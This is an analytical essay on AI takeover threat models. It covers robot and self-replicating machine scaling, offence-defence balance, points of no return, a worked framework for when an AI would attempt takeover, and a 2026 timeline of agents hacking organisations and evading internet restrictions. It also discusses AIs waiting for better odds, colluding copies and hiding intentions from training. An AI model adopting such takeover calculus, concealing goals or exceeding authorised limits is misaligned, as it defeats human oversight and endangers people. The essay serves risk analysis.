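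Most forecasters expect humanoid robot production to roughly double each year. The market research firm IDC predicts growth of nearly 95% a year, to more than 510,000 robots in 2030 (*From Task Execution to Value Creation*, 2026). In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière found that production had been doubling every six months, but they call this pace "probably anomalous" because production started from almost nothing and few buyers had productive work for the robots. Faster growth would run into shortages of parts. Supply is tightest for reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Existing factories make enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

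Denain and Rivière then asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. Factories would spend much of 2028 expanding. They thought production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year was clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Even at 10 million a year, making 100 million would take another ten years unless output kept growing. But they assumed that ordinary managers and workers would run the expansion, and they left out robots that build other robots.

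Binder includes those robots. He used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and calculated how fast the system could copy itself if it no longer needed human workers. It could double about once a year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction time. Growth would be slower at first because the present economy has few autonomous robots. Electricity generation, for instance, would take about four years to double. This growth would begin only once AI can do the mental work that people do, and Binder leaves open whether that will be in 2030 or 2050.

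The table also assumes that robots never wear out. If output doubled yearly and each robot lasted one year, about half of all robots ever made would be working at any time, and every target would be reached a year later. If each robot lasted only a week and nobody could repair it, about one in 75 would be working, and the delay would be about six years. So Lee's concern about durability matters a lot if robots last weeks, but fairly little if they last several years.

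### Machines that copy themselves

Robots may not be the first way AI becomes self-sufficient. Cotra describes another, in which superintelligent systems direct people and robots in a laboratory to create small, partly biological machines that reproduce by themselves. She has suggested that AI might eventually run inside microscopic, bacteria-like machines that would copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

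This could break the limit because it would avoid nearly everything that makes the robot route slow. The machines would not need a quartz mine, reducers or specialists in Taiwan. On paper, a machine that weighed a trillionth of a gram and doubled every three hours would multiply into a million tonnes of machines in ten days if it never ran short of materials. Real bacteria run short very quickly. Larger organisms might also work. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on LessWrong, proposed breeding something like fruit flies, which can double their combined weight in one to three days, and merging them into large biological robots.

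Bacteria show that tiny machines can copy themselves without a supply chain, but not that anybody could design one to order. Besides copying itself, such a machine would have to run an AI or build and power something that could.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superhuman AI to design new life forms quickly. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that this is hard to reconcile with their own view that nobody, however clever, could predict the results of natural selection in detail. If some systems are that complicated, intelligence alone may not be enough to redesign them. In the debate, Lee accepted that sufficiently clever AI would probably "figure something out", but thought that a wholly different technology might take decades to develop. Cotra answered that it is hard to justify a very low probability for a faster breakthrough.

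Neither has much direct evidence, since no AI far more intelligent than people has tried. In the earlier formula for the earliest date, the biological route needs very high capability and might then have a short execution time. A forecast of robot production doesn't limit how soon this route could work. Anyone who believes that extinction must wait for 100 million robots has to assume that the biological route would take even longer.

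### What dependence does not prevent

An AI could take over the world and keep people as workers. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could hold firm control while relying on humans for important physical tasks. AI Impacts objects that this would require the cooperation of everyone with the relevant skills, across many countries, which is harder than winning over a few chosen helpers. That is a serious obstacle for an AI that is still hiding, but an AI that had already taken over and controlled the food supply and the police would not need to persuade people to work.

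AI's dependence on people would not protect everyone either. If AI needed 50 million workers, they would make up about 0.6% of humanity. The total would be larger because those workers would need farmers, doctors and others to support them, but an AI could still kill most people without cutting off its own power supply.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, reach a similar result with a mathematical model in which the human and AI populations affect each other's growth. AI systems multiply as people deploy them, and occasional failures knock out many copies at once. If the AI cannot repair itself, a shrinking human population restores fewer copies, so there are fewer AI systems to do harm. Under the model's assumptions, the human population may decline but never reaches zero. This protection disappears once AI can recover without people. The AI systems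 in the model spread by a kind of natural selection and make no plans, so the result does not apply to a single deliberate attack.

Some attackers would not care what happened afterwards. AI Impacts notes that an AI without long-term goals might be indifferent to its own survival, although it would also have less reason to seize power. AI Impacts does not rule out an AI committing the equivalent of a human murder-suicide. AI's dependence on people would also not deter humans who want mass death and use an obedient AI to cause it.

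An AI might also misjudge how much it depends on people. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain, and nobody can tell whether those people are replaceable. The AI might not be able to tell either. A cautious AI would wait, but one that expected its developers to shut it down next month would have little to lose by trying to do without people, even if it thought its power supply would probably fail.

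## How defence raises or lowers the difficulty

Each industry that companies automate makes AI a little less dependent on people, so a takeover becomes easier even if AI gets no cleverer. Better computer security, vaccines and monitoring make a takeover harder. The earliest date of a catastrophe therefore depends on which way the takeover threshold moves and how fast.

### Moore's Law of Mad Science

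Yudkowsky proposed a rule for the direction in his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He called it Moore's Law of Mad Science. Under this law, the IQ that somebody would need in order to destroy the world falls by one point every year and a half. (The original Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.)

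The argument behind this joke is that faster computers let people build AI with less understanding of how intelligence works, because trial and error can replace insight. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence with no understanding. But Yudkowsky saw no reason why faster computers would help anyone make an AI safe. So as computers improve, more people become able to build a dangerous AI without knowing how to build a safe one.

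Nobody has measured either number in the rule, but taking it literally shows how much a small fall in the required IQ could matter. Suppose destroying the world required an IQ of 160 in 2008. By 2026 the requirement would have fallen by 12 points, to 148. If IQ followed a bell curve that far from the average, about 260,000 people alive today would meet the old requirement and about 5.6 million would meet the new one.

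The rule doesn't account for defence. Yudkowsky worried that defence would lag, because weapons tend to require much less sophistication than protection against them. People had guns centuries before they had bullet-proof vests, and used smallpox as a weapon before anyone had a vaccine. There is still no shield against a nuclear explosion. But vaccination eventually wiped out smallpox, so a late defence can still work if enough people survive until it arrives.

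### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball.

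Bostrom's main example is a world in which anybody can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Physicists did not know that in advance, and Bostrom thinks we were lucky it turned out that way.

The hypothesis is that continued progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present condition. He says this condition has three features. Governments cannot watch people closely enough to stop every serious crime, and countries have no reliable way to cooperate when their own security is at stake. People also have very different motives, and a few of them, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

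Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. This is a much lower threshold than extinction or takeover. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability. The comparisons with AI in the last column are this text's own.

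| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | A similar danger from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | A freely available model guides anybody through making a deadly pathogen |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain by doing something hugely destructive | A nuclear war that whoever strikes first will win | Rival governments rush untested AI into their armies |
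| 2b | Many people each do slight harm for their own benefit | Ordinary emissions that heat the Earth by 15 or 20°C | People hand over one decision after another until they lose control |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | A developer unknowingly trains a hostile AI that can take over |

A defence against one type of danger may do nothing about another. Stricter checks on laboratory staff could stop a lone attacker, but they would not end an arms race. Greater caution helps most against hidden dangers, but even careful people make mistakes. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a new hydrogen bomb would yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. It did, and the yield was 15 megatons.

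Reducing the number of people who want to destroy the world would also help surprisingly little. Bostrom estimates that halving that number would cut the danger from easily available weapons by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would need one such person to devastate civilisation or thousands of them. If the number needed could lie anywhere within a range of three to six orders of magnitude, halving the number of such people covers only a tenth to a twentieth of that range.

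Bostrom puts more hope in the order of inventions, which researchers and governments can change by slowing work on dangerous technologies and speeding up work on protective ones, so that the protection comes first or at least soon afterwards. Even a short delay may help, because at first a new weapon is often difficult to use and only a few laboratories have the equipment.

If a weapon were easy to make from common materials, Bostrom thinks only extremely effective policing could stop it. He imagines everyone wearing a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. He deliberately says almost nothing about the drawbacks, which he considers well known.

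Such a system would make an attack much harder for a lone terrorist. But it would make takeover easier for a head of government, or for the AI that analysed the recordings, because whoever controlled the system could find and stop any opponent.

### Why the number of actors matters

When a technology becomes cheaper, more people can use it, and even a tiny risk from each of them adds up. If each of *n* independent actors has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one does is therefore:

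**yearly risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Suppose each actor has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. With ten actors, the yearly risk is about 1%. With 100 it is 9.5%, and with 1,000 it is 63%. Risk accumulates over the years in the same way, so 100 actors over ten years pose the same risk as 1,000 actors over one year.

The result changes a great deal if the actors are not independent. A thousand copies of one AI might all behave the same way. If either all of them attacked or none did, the yearly risk would be only 0.1%, but any attack would come from all thousand copies at once, leaving none to help with defence.

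Most real cases probably lie between fully independent and fully correlated risks. Suppose that a thousand AI systems share a training method that has a 50% chance of making them all harmless and a 50% chance of leaving each with a 0.2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. The average yearly risk per system is still 0.1%, but the chance of a catastrophe in the first year is 43%, rather than the 63% it would be if the systems were independent. The cumulative risk rises to about 50% over ten years and then stays there, whereas a thousand independent systems would almost certainly have caused a catastrophe by then.

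Monitoring reduces *p*. If it stopped 90% of attempts by a thousand independent actors, the yearly risk would fall from 63% to 9.5%. If it stopped 99%, the risk would fall to 1%. But monitoring has to become more reliable as the number of actors grows. With a million actors, it would have to stop 99,999 of every 100,000 attempts to keep the risk at 1%. It would also have to avoid any weakness that many attackers could exploit at once.

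### Attack and defence in four fields

The *offence-defence balance* is the effort an attack takes relative to the effort of stopping it. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines whether AI systems that obey their owners could stop hostile ones capable of taking over. It rates the balance field by field but describes its ratings as speculative. One reader welcomed the subject but found the post long and vague for the number of ideas in it.

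The post's most useful point is that defences can each be quite weak if an attacker has to get through all of them, but must be much stronger if getting through any one is enough. Five independent layers that each stop 80% of attacks would together let through only about one in 3,000. But if there are five separate ways to take over, and the defence against each works 80% of the time, an attacker who tries all five has a 67% chance of success.

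**Computer security.** An attacker needs to find only one flaw, so defenders have to fix them all. In the long run, though, defenders have some large advantages. They have the source code, can search it for flaws before releasing a program, and can send one repair to every user. The post also suggests formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. AI could greatly reduce the work this takes.

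The short run is more worrying because people are slow to install fixes. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw WannaCry exploited about two months before the attack began in May 2017, but WannaCry still spread to more than 200,000 computers. If AI finds flaws faster than hospitals and power companies can update their machines, it will help attackers first. Tests of how well AI can hack measure its ability to attack, but not how quickly defenders install fixes.

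The post rates biology as strongly favouring attackers today. The 2026 trials with beginners only partly support the view that AI is helping attackers further, because AI clearly improved the beginners' work on a computer but not in the laboratory.

Defenders could use AI to detect outbreaks sooner, screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences and design vaccines. But faster vaccine design might save less time than it seems. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators did not authorise it for another 11 months, most of which was spent on testing and manufacture.

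Clean air works even against a pathogen nobody has seen before, and it doesn't have to stop every infection. If each infected person would normally infect three others, an outbreak shrinks once filters, ultraviolet lamps and other measures prevent more than two-thirds of infections. An attacker could respond by using a more contagious pathogen or releasing one in many places at once, but would then need more skill and more helpers.

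**Persuasion.** The post proposes ways to authenticate pictures and text, and a "digital immune system" that would protect important people from manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggest that people need some help resisting persuasion, but the participants heard no opposing arguments. In an election, each party would have its own AI, and much of the effect might cancel out. The attacker's advantage is probably greatest when someone such as a general talks privately to one trusted AI, because he hears no opposing argument.

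**Military force.** Nuclear weapons protect countries by threatening retaliation. They also make a takeover harder, because an attacker would have to disable or take control of them. The threat depends on some weapons surviving a first strike. Bostrom notes that American war plans favoured striking first much more strongly until the mid-1960s, when both superpowers had forces that could survive an attack. Missile submarines helped because they were hard to find.

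He then imagines a technology, perhaps supplied by AI, that makes submarines easy to track. Each country could describe its own tracking system as defensive, but whoever attacked first might win. Automated armies could also lower the threshold by making coups easier. The post recommends protection against drones and stronger physical security for power grids and data centres, which would help against small forces. The evidence is weakest in this field, where most of the arguments rest on the Cold War.

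### Whether good AIs could protect people from bad ones

Most people do not want to destroy the world, so most AI systems might be on the side of the defenders. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky argued that such a majority would be enough only if the first powerful AI could not cause a global catastrophe by itself, and if a majority of friendly AIs could protect humanity from a few hostile ones. Humanity was in a similar position before nuclear and biological weapons, when criminals could do a lot of damage but could not destroy civilisation.

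Yudkowsky doubted that the first condition would hold, because he expected AI to improve in sudden jumps. One AI might then become unbeatable before even a rival only days behind could respond. Progress since 2008 has been more gradual, and several companies have built systems of similar ability. This makes a useful majority of friendly AIs more plausible than it seemed to him, although self-accelerating research could still produce such a jump.

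He also described a hopeless case in which a single AI could destroy humanity despite all the friendly ones, and no AI could stop people from building more AIs. Somebody would then eventually build the fatal one. He compared this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs appears.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that AI could strengthen defence. If the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, as in the *AI 2027* scenario, he argues that the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then. With more advanced technology, he suggests, people could have microscopic air filters inside their bodies, or receive instructions for adjusting their immune systems as soon as a new pathogen appears.

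This is a good objection to any story in which attackers build very quickly while defenders work at the pace of 2025. But it assumes that people let the second AI start in time. Owners would have to agree to changes in their buildings, and somebody would have to pay for them before the danger was obvious.

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, is much more pessimistic. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that good AIs would fail to protect the world in many scenarios. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.) One reason is that attack may be easier than defence, so a smaller or less capable AI could do more damage than a larger or more capable one could prevent.

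Defence could also be harder because people might not trust a good AI enough to give it the access it needed. They would have reason to hesitate, since an AI that controlled a country's networks and weapons could take over much more easily if it turned out to be hostile. A hostile AI would not need their trust if it stole its access.

Defenders would also accept limits that attackers ignore. Byrnes expects responsible people to be reluctant to use AI aggressively. The LessWrong post describes the legal limits. An AI working for a security company could protect its clients' computers but do little elsewhere. An AI working for the police could act only after somebody broke the law, and only in its own country. If a hostile AI gained power entirely by legal means, the police would have no grounds to stop it. Its owner might even want it to take over.

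Byrnes doubts that better computer security, international cooperation or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The other options he considers are extreme. People could forcibly stop anyone from building AGI, let a friendly AI defend the world without accepting human correction, or build an enormous defence system after an AI had already caused a disaster. He thinks people are unlikely to do any of these, and that small mistakes could make them disastrous.

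Many useful defences do not require anyone to trust a powerful AI. A filter removes pathogens no matter who designed them, and people can check a mathematical proof of a program's security without trusting the AI that wrote it. Defenders who obey the law can also rent whole data centres, raise money openly and ask governments for help, while a fugitive AI has to steal or hide. If the defenders had 100 times as much computing power, they could run 100 copies of an AI for every hostile copy. Some attackers will probably fail, which might persuade people to give the defenders more authority.

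Defenders may also have a head start, since companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them. Whether this is enough depends on how long defences take to install. Suppose AI capability doubles every four months and a new defence takes a year to install. An attacker with the newest AI would then face defences designed by systems one-eighth as capable. If defenders had each model six months before anyone else, the gap would shrink to a factor of about 2.8. If capability doubled every two months, the gap would be a factor of eight even with the head start.

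Open release would remove defenders' head start. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a careful Dr Good, who discovers how to build a superintelligence but waits to switch it on until he has tested it. If he has published his work, a careless Dr Amoral can download it and switch it on at once, so the timing depends on the most careless person in the world. Open models do help defenders whom companies would otherwise leave out, but those defenders still need time to install the defences they design.

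### What each trend does to the earliest date

The earlier formula treated the capability a route requires as fixed. Suppose instead that it changes at a steady rate. If AI capability doubles *g* times a year and the difficulty of the route doubles *d* times a year, the gap closes at *g* − *d* doublings a year:

**time to threshold = log₂(Dᵢ / C) ÷ (g − d)**

If the route is getting easier, *d* is negative. The table applies this to the invented hard route, which needed 16.9 doublings, and leaves out the six months of execution time.

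| Difficulty of the hard route | AI doubles every 4 months | AI doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 4.2 years | 6.2 years |
| Stays the same | 5.6 years | 9.9 years |
| Doubles every year | 8.5 years | 23.7 years |
| Doubles every 7 months | 13.2 years | Never |

Defences that keep improving gain far more time than a single improvement. Making the hard route ten times harder once would delay its threshold by only 13 months in the fast case. Doubling the difficulty every year would delay the threshold by almost three years. If defences improved as quickly as AI, AI would never reach the threshold, which is the best outcome a majority of good AIs could achieve.

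Automated factories and armies, and AI that can guide beginners, bring forward the earliest date a catastrophe could happen. Clean air, verified software and DNA screening push that date back. More actors don't necessarily change the date, but they make an attempt soon after it more likely.

Nobody knows whether *d* is positive or negative for any real route. The sign may well differ between routes, in which case the earliest date depends on the worst-defended one. The experiments on laboratory work and persuasion gave AI to the person making the weapon or the argument, and never to anyone trying to stop them, so they can show that attackers are improving but not whether defenders are improving faster.

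## Which scenarios leave people a chance to respond

An AI takeover may become inevitable long before it happens. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that people trying to prevent one should therefore plan around the *point of no return*, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. If an AI took over in 2035 but nobody could have stopped it after 2031, a research project that finished in 2033 would be too late.

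Kokotajlo gives three examples of people losing their chance to respond before any AI has seized power. In the first, a company keeps a superhuman AI locked up, but nobody knows how to align it, and rivals will release their own before anyone can persuade them of the danger. People have already lost, even though the AIs might need years to conquer the world. In the second, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that politicians will not slow their development or keep them out of positions of power. In the third, AI is good only at persuasion, but it has made politics so tribal that no government or company listens to warnings.

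The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kokotajlo quotes, makes the same point about climate change. He says that because its effects are so delayed, people should focus on "the time when you can do something about it".

One reader of *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* objected that a point of no return depends on what people are able to do, so it is not a fact about the world. The last moment at which you can stop a falling ball with a net, for example, depends on how strong the net is. The reader also doubted that anyone could identify a single date, since people lost some influence over AI when OpenAI was founded, and arguably when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Kokotajlo largely agreed, but said he had defined the point for a particular group, starting from the influence that group has now.

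The comparison to a net is useful because it implies that people can move the date of the point of no return (PONR). A government that can shut down data centres reaches that point later than a researcher who can only publish papers. A gradual loss of influence can also be described without a single date. If people's ability to reduce the risk halves every two years, a project that succeeds in two years does half as much good as it would today, and one that takes six years does an eighth as much. Kokotajlo evidently became dissatisfied with the concept, since he published a post called *Replacement for PONR concept* in September 2022.

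### Why economic growth is a poor signal

Many people expect to see a warning in economic data. Christiano, for instance, defined a slow transition to advanced AI as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, so people would almost certainly notice.

Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that the point of no return could easily come before AI speeds up the whole economy. For the economy to speed up, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies have to design products and build factories. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could not have that effect, but it might still be worth the money as a political faction's secret strategist. Governments in a new cold war might also keep their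 best AI to themselves, so it would do little for growth.

Kokotajlo thinks a hostile AI would only need to neutralise the people who oppose it, currently a small group of researchers, so it might not have to win a political struggle. If the method meant to make the AI safe had failed, the AI would only have to convince the authorities that the method had worked and that its critics were paranoid, which many respected people would probably be saying already.

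Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700 Europeans ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not take off until about 1850. He thinks it was already fairly clear by 1700 who would dominate the world. That is debatable, because Europeans had not conquered India or China, and he warns against relying heavily on the comparison.

One objection is that AI can be useful in far more ways than it can be catastrophic, so some extra growth should come before any point of no return. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth might require AI to automate 30% of human tasks, and that those tasks might well include enough to cause at least one point of no return. He claims only that the order is uncertain, and this argument supports that. He accepts that the market value of the leading AI companies would be a better signal than growth.

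In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates how long it will take to get from AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs to AI that is obviously smarter than the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that it will take less than a year, a 50% chance of less than four years and a 75% chance of less than ten. He expects companies to take longer than this transition to adopt the earlier systems. If he is right, superhuman AI will probably arrive while much of the economy still looks normal.

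### Easy or hard, fast or slow

How much warning people get depends on how hard takeover is and how fast AI improves. Takeover counts as easy here if AIs not much better than skilled humans could manage it, and hard if it needs AI far beyond any human. In this example, AI starts to cause alarming incidents at some level of capability, and a takeover requires four times that level in the easy case and 1,000 times in the hard case. These multiples are invented. The times below exclude the time needed to carry out a takeover and use the same fast and slow doubling times as before, four and seven months. The last column names the people whose views come closest to each case, though none of them uses these four cases.

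| Takeover | AI progress | From first incidents to threshold | What people might notice first | Closest to the views of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Fast | 8 months | Incidents inside AI companies, if anything | Christiano |
| Easy | Slow | 14 months | Repeated incidents involving many developers | Karnofsky |
| Hard | Fast | 3.3 years | AI doing most AI research | Yudkowsky and Soares; *AI 2027* |
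| Hard | Slow | 5.8 years | Robots, lost jobs and faster growth | Lee |

If takeover is easy and progress is fast, the first dangerous model may be one that a company has not released. Eight months is too short to pass most laws, so the company would already need good security, close monitoring of its own models and somebody with the authority to stop a training run.

If takeover is easy but progress is slow, people get more warnings but may grow used to them, because they survived the earlier ones. Many developers would also reach a dangerous level and stay there, so the small yearly risk from each would add up. Defences would have to cover every developer, including those who ignore the rules, and governments would need to limit what AI is allowed to control.

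When takeover is hard and progress is fast, AI becomes extremely useful for research before it can defeat everyone. People could use it to work on alignment and security, but they would have to decide quickly what to trust it with. Governments would probably need to agree in advance on how to slow development if this work fell behind.

If both are on people's side, ordinary politics has a reasonable chance of working. Voters would see the economy change years before any AI could take over. They would mainly need to preserve their ability to change their minds, which they could lose by handing over power too early.

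Difficulty matters more for how long people have to respond than it did for the earliest date. When progress is fast, takeover being 250 times harder in the second case than in the first delays the threshold by only 2.7 years. That delay hardly affects a forecast for the century, but it gives people five times as long to respond.

### Using the extra time

In an essay written after his 2021 report, Carlsmith expects that somewhat weaker AIs will have spent time improving computer security, testing the systems that monitor AI and helping with alignment research before the first superintelligence arrives. The harder takeover is, the longer people can use these AIs before any of them becomes dangerous.

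Human effort alone probably would not keep up with AI progress. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of the work on AI risk, has grown 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, it would grow 33% to 95% in three years. AI capability that doubled every four months would grow 512-fold over the same period. How much extra time helps therefore depends heavily on whether people can trust the work AI does for them. Carlsmith worries that AIs assigned to restrain a more powerful one might join it instead.

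### Failed attempts as warnings

Another reason to want takeover to be hard is that weak AI systems might try something and fail where people can see it. Carlsmith distinguishes local from global vulnerability. Under local vulnerability, an AI might, for example, manipulate its own training to protect its goals, but it could not go on to take over the world, so people can learn from the failure and try again. Under global vulnerability, a failure to control the AI might be impossible to reverse.

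More generations of AI below the threshold mean more opportunities for a warning. If each generation independently had a 20% chance of making a visible failed attempt, the chance of at least one warning would be 36% over two generations and 89% over ten.

But the chances would not be independent if most models were clever enough to wait until they were likely to win. The visible attempts would then come from the few that were impatient or misjudged their odds. Developers might fix those few and conclude that they had solved the problem. They might even make it worse if training an AI not to get caught taught it to hide its intentions better.

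Waiting is risky for the AI too. AI companies replace their best models every few months, and the next model might have different goals. An AI might therefore have to choose between a poor chance of taking over now and no chance later. One that expects its successor to share its goals can wait. Carlsmith notes that an AI whose only goal is to finish a ten-minute task has no time to take over.

### Why an AI with poor odds might cooperate

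An AI might also decide that cooperation is the better deal. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, criticises the usual argument that power is useful for almost any goal, so almost any capable AI will seek it. Power may be useful and still not be worth the risk. In his later essay he compares an AI's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative, using the chance of success and four other factors:

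- **Satisfaction** is how good the AI thinks the alternative is.
- **Ambition** is how much it values what it would gain by succeeding.
- **Inhibition** is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way.
- **Failure aversion** is how much it wants to avoid trying and failing.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She would have an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would have to lie, steal and spend the rest of her life on the run.

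Carlsmith does not put values on her preferences, so the following ones are invented. Say she values her present life at 40 and life on the run with the money at 100. Failure, which might mean prison, is worth minus 60, and her dislike of lying and stealing costs her 10 whether or not she succeeds. Trying is then worth half of 100, minus half of 60, minus 10, which comes to 10. She is better off keeping her job. To find how good her odds would have to be before she tried, we can rearrange the sum:

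**break-even chance = (satisfaction + inhibition + cost of failure) ÷ (ambition + cost of failure)**

For her this is 110 ÷ 160, or about 69%. The same sum works for an AI:

| The AI's situation | Satisfaction | Inhibition | Ambition | Cost of failure | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same values as the employee | 40 | 10 | 100 | 60 | 69% |
| People treat it better | 70 | 10 | 100 | 60 | 88% |
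| It has no inhibitions | 40 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 63% |
| It expects deletion whatever it does | 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10% |

If an attack has a 50% chance of success, the AI cooperates in the first three cases and attacks in the last. In the first case, defences that cut the chance from 80% to 50% would make the AI cooperate, but defences that cut it from 99% to 80% would not. Added difficulty deters an AI only if it pushes the chance of success below the break-even point.

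If takeover is very easy, most of these considerations disappear. The AI hardly needs to think about failure, and it has so many possible methods that it can probably find one it doesn't mind using. Even a slight preference for ruling the world might then be enough to motivate a takeover. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk depend more than people realise on takeover being this easy. He finds it "disturbingly plausible", but not obvious, that the first superintelligence would have such an advantage if progress were very rapid.

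When takeover is harder, imperfect safeguards can work together. Carlsmith compares this with crime, which societies reduce both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. A hard takeover might also require several AIs to conspire. If a plan needed five AIs and each had an independent 50% chance of joining, all five would join about 3% of the time. The chance could be close to 50% if all five were copies of one model.

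One reader of *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* was sceptical that an AI good enough to help people align a superintelligence would still prefer to cooperate. The AI would have to believe that people would reward it fairly afterwards, and people would need some way to check its work. The reader found no existing method very promising. This is a strong objection to relying on a bargain with the most capable systems, but a weaker one for earlier systems, whose work people can still check and which are less likely to succeed in taking over.

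Matthew Barnett, replying to Carlsmith, was less worried about takeover because he thought even a powerful AI had a lot to lose from violence. He thought it more likely that AIs would lawfully outcompete people and gradually acquire most of the wealth, which he did not consider especially bad. If he is right, extinction is less likely, but people could still permanently lose control of their future.

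### When harder takeover does not help

An AI would not need to win a fight to gain power if people gave it that power voluntarily. Making a violent takeover harder could even make the danger harder to notice, because a patient AI would have more reason to wait until people could not do without it.

A discussion of *AI timelines and points of no return* concerns a "soft" point of no return, at which people could still turn AI off but no longer have the political will. One reader objected that political will comes and goes, so its absence today does not mean that the point has passed. That seems right for now, but it would become less true as hospitals, armies and power companies lost the ability to work without AI, because switching it off would get harder each year.

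A higher threshold also means the first AI able to take over is more capable. It might be better at hiding its goals, and methods that worked on weaker systems might fail on it. Carlsmith links this to the common warning that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Yudkowsky thinks slow progress does not remove this problem, because people must still move at some point from systems that cannot defeat them to systems that can. He is right that no test on the weaker systems could be conclusive, but a method that had kept working through ten generations would deserve more confidence than one tried only twice.

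Delay could also make AI less safe, because the longer AI takes to reach the threshold, the more likely developers are to have replaced today's methods. Forethought suggests that current systems may be unusually safe because they learn first from human writing, which gives them a good understanding of human values. Developers would probably find it harder to instil those values in a system that had learned from scratch by winning strategy games.

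Finally, rapid self-improvement could use up most of the extra time. In the hard case above, AI needs ten doublings between the first incidents and the threshold. These take 40 months if each doubling takes four months, but only 20 if each takes two. A takeover that required new factories would still leave people the time it took to build them, if people could see the factories and were willing to act.

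### Whether warnings lead to action

The events of 2026 are the best evidence so far of how people respond to warnings. In August, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking ability.

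OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large run. Astra was the first model the company had rated "Critical" for hacking ability, although the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Later that month, after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

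These decisions show that AI companies will sometimes accept delays after failures far less serious than a catastrophe, which sceptics of warning shots might not have expected. But each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to continue. In February, Semafor had reported that Anthropic was dropping its pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. If other companies do the same, a warning is least likely to stop them when the race is close.

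Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more coordinated response on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted independent evaluators working inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models for safety reasons.

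The American government's main response was also voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The same day, he vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 4 October, according to Gizmodo, he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, and another exchange was due by November.

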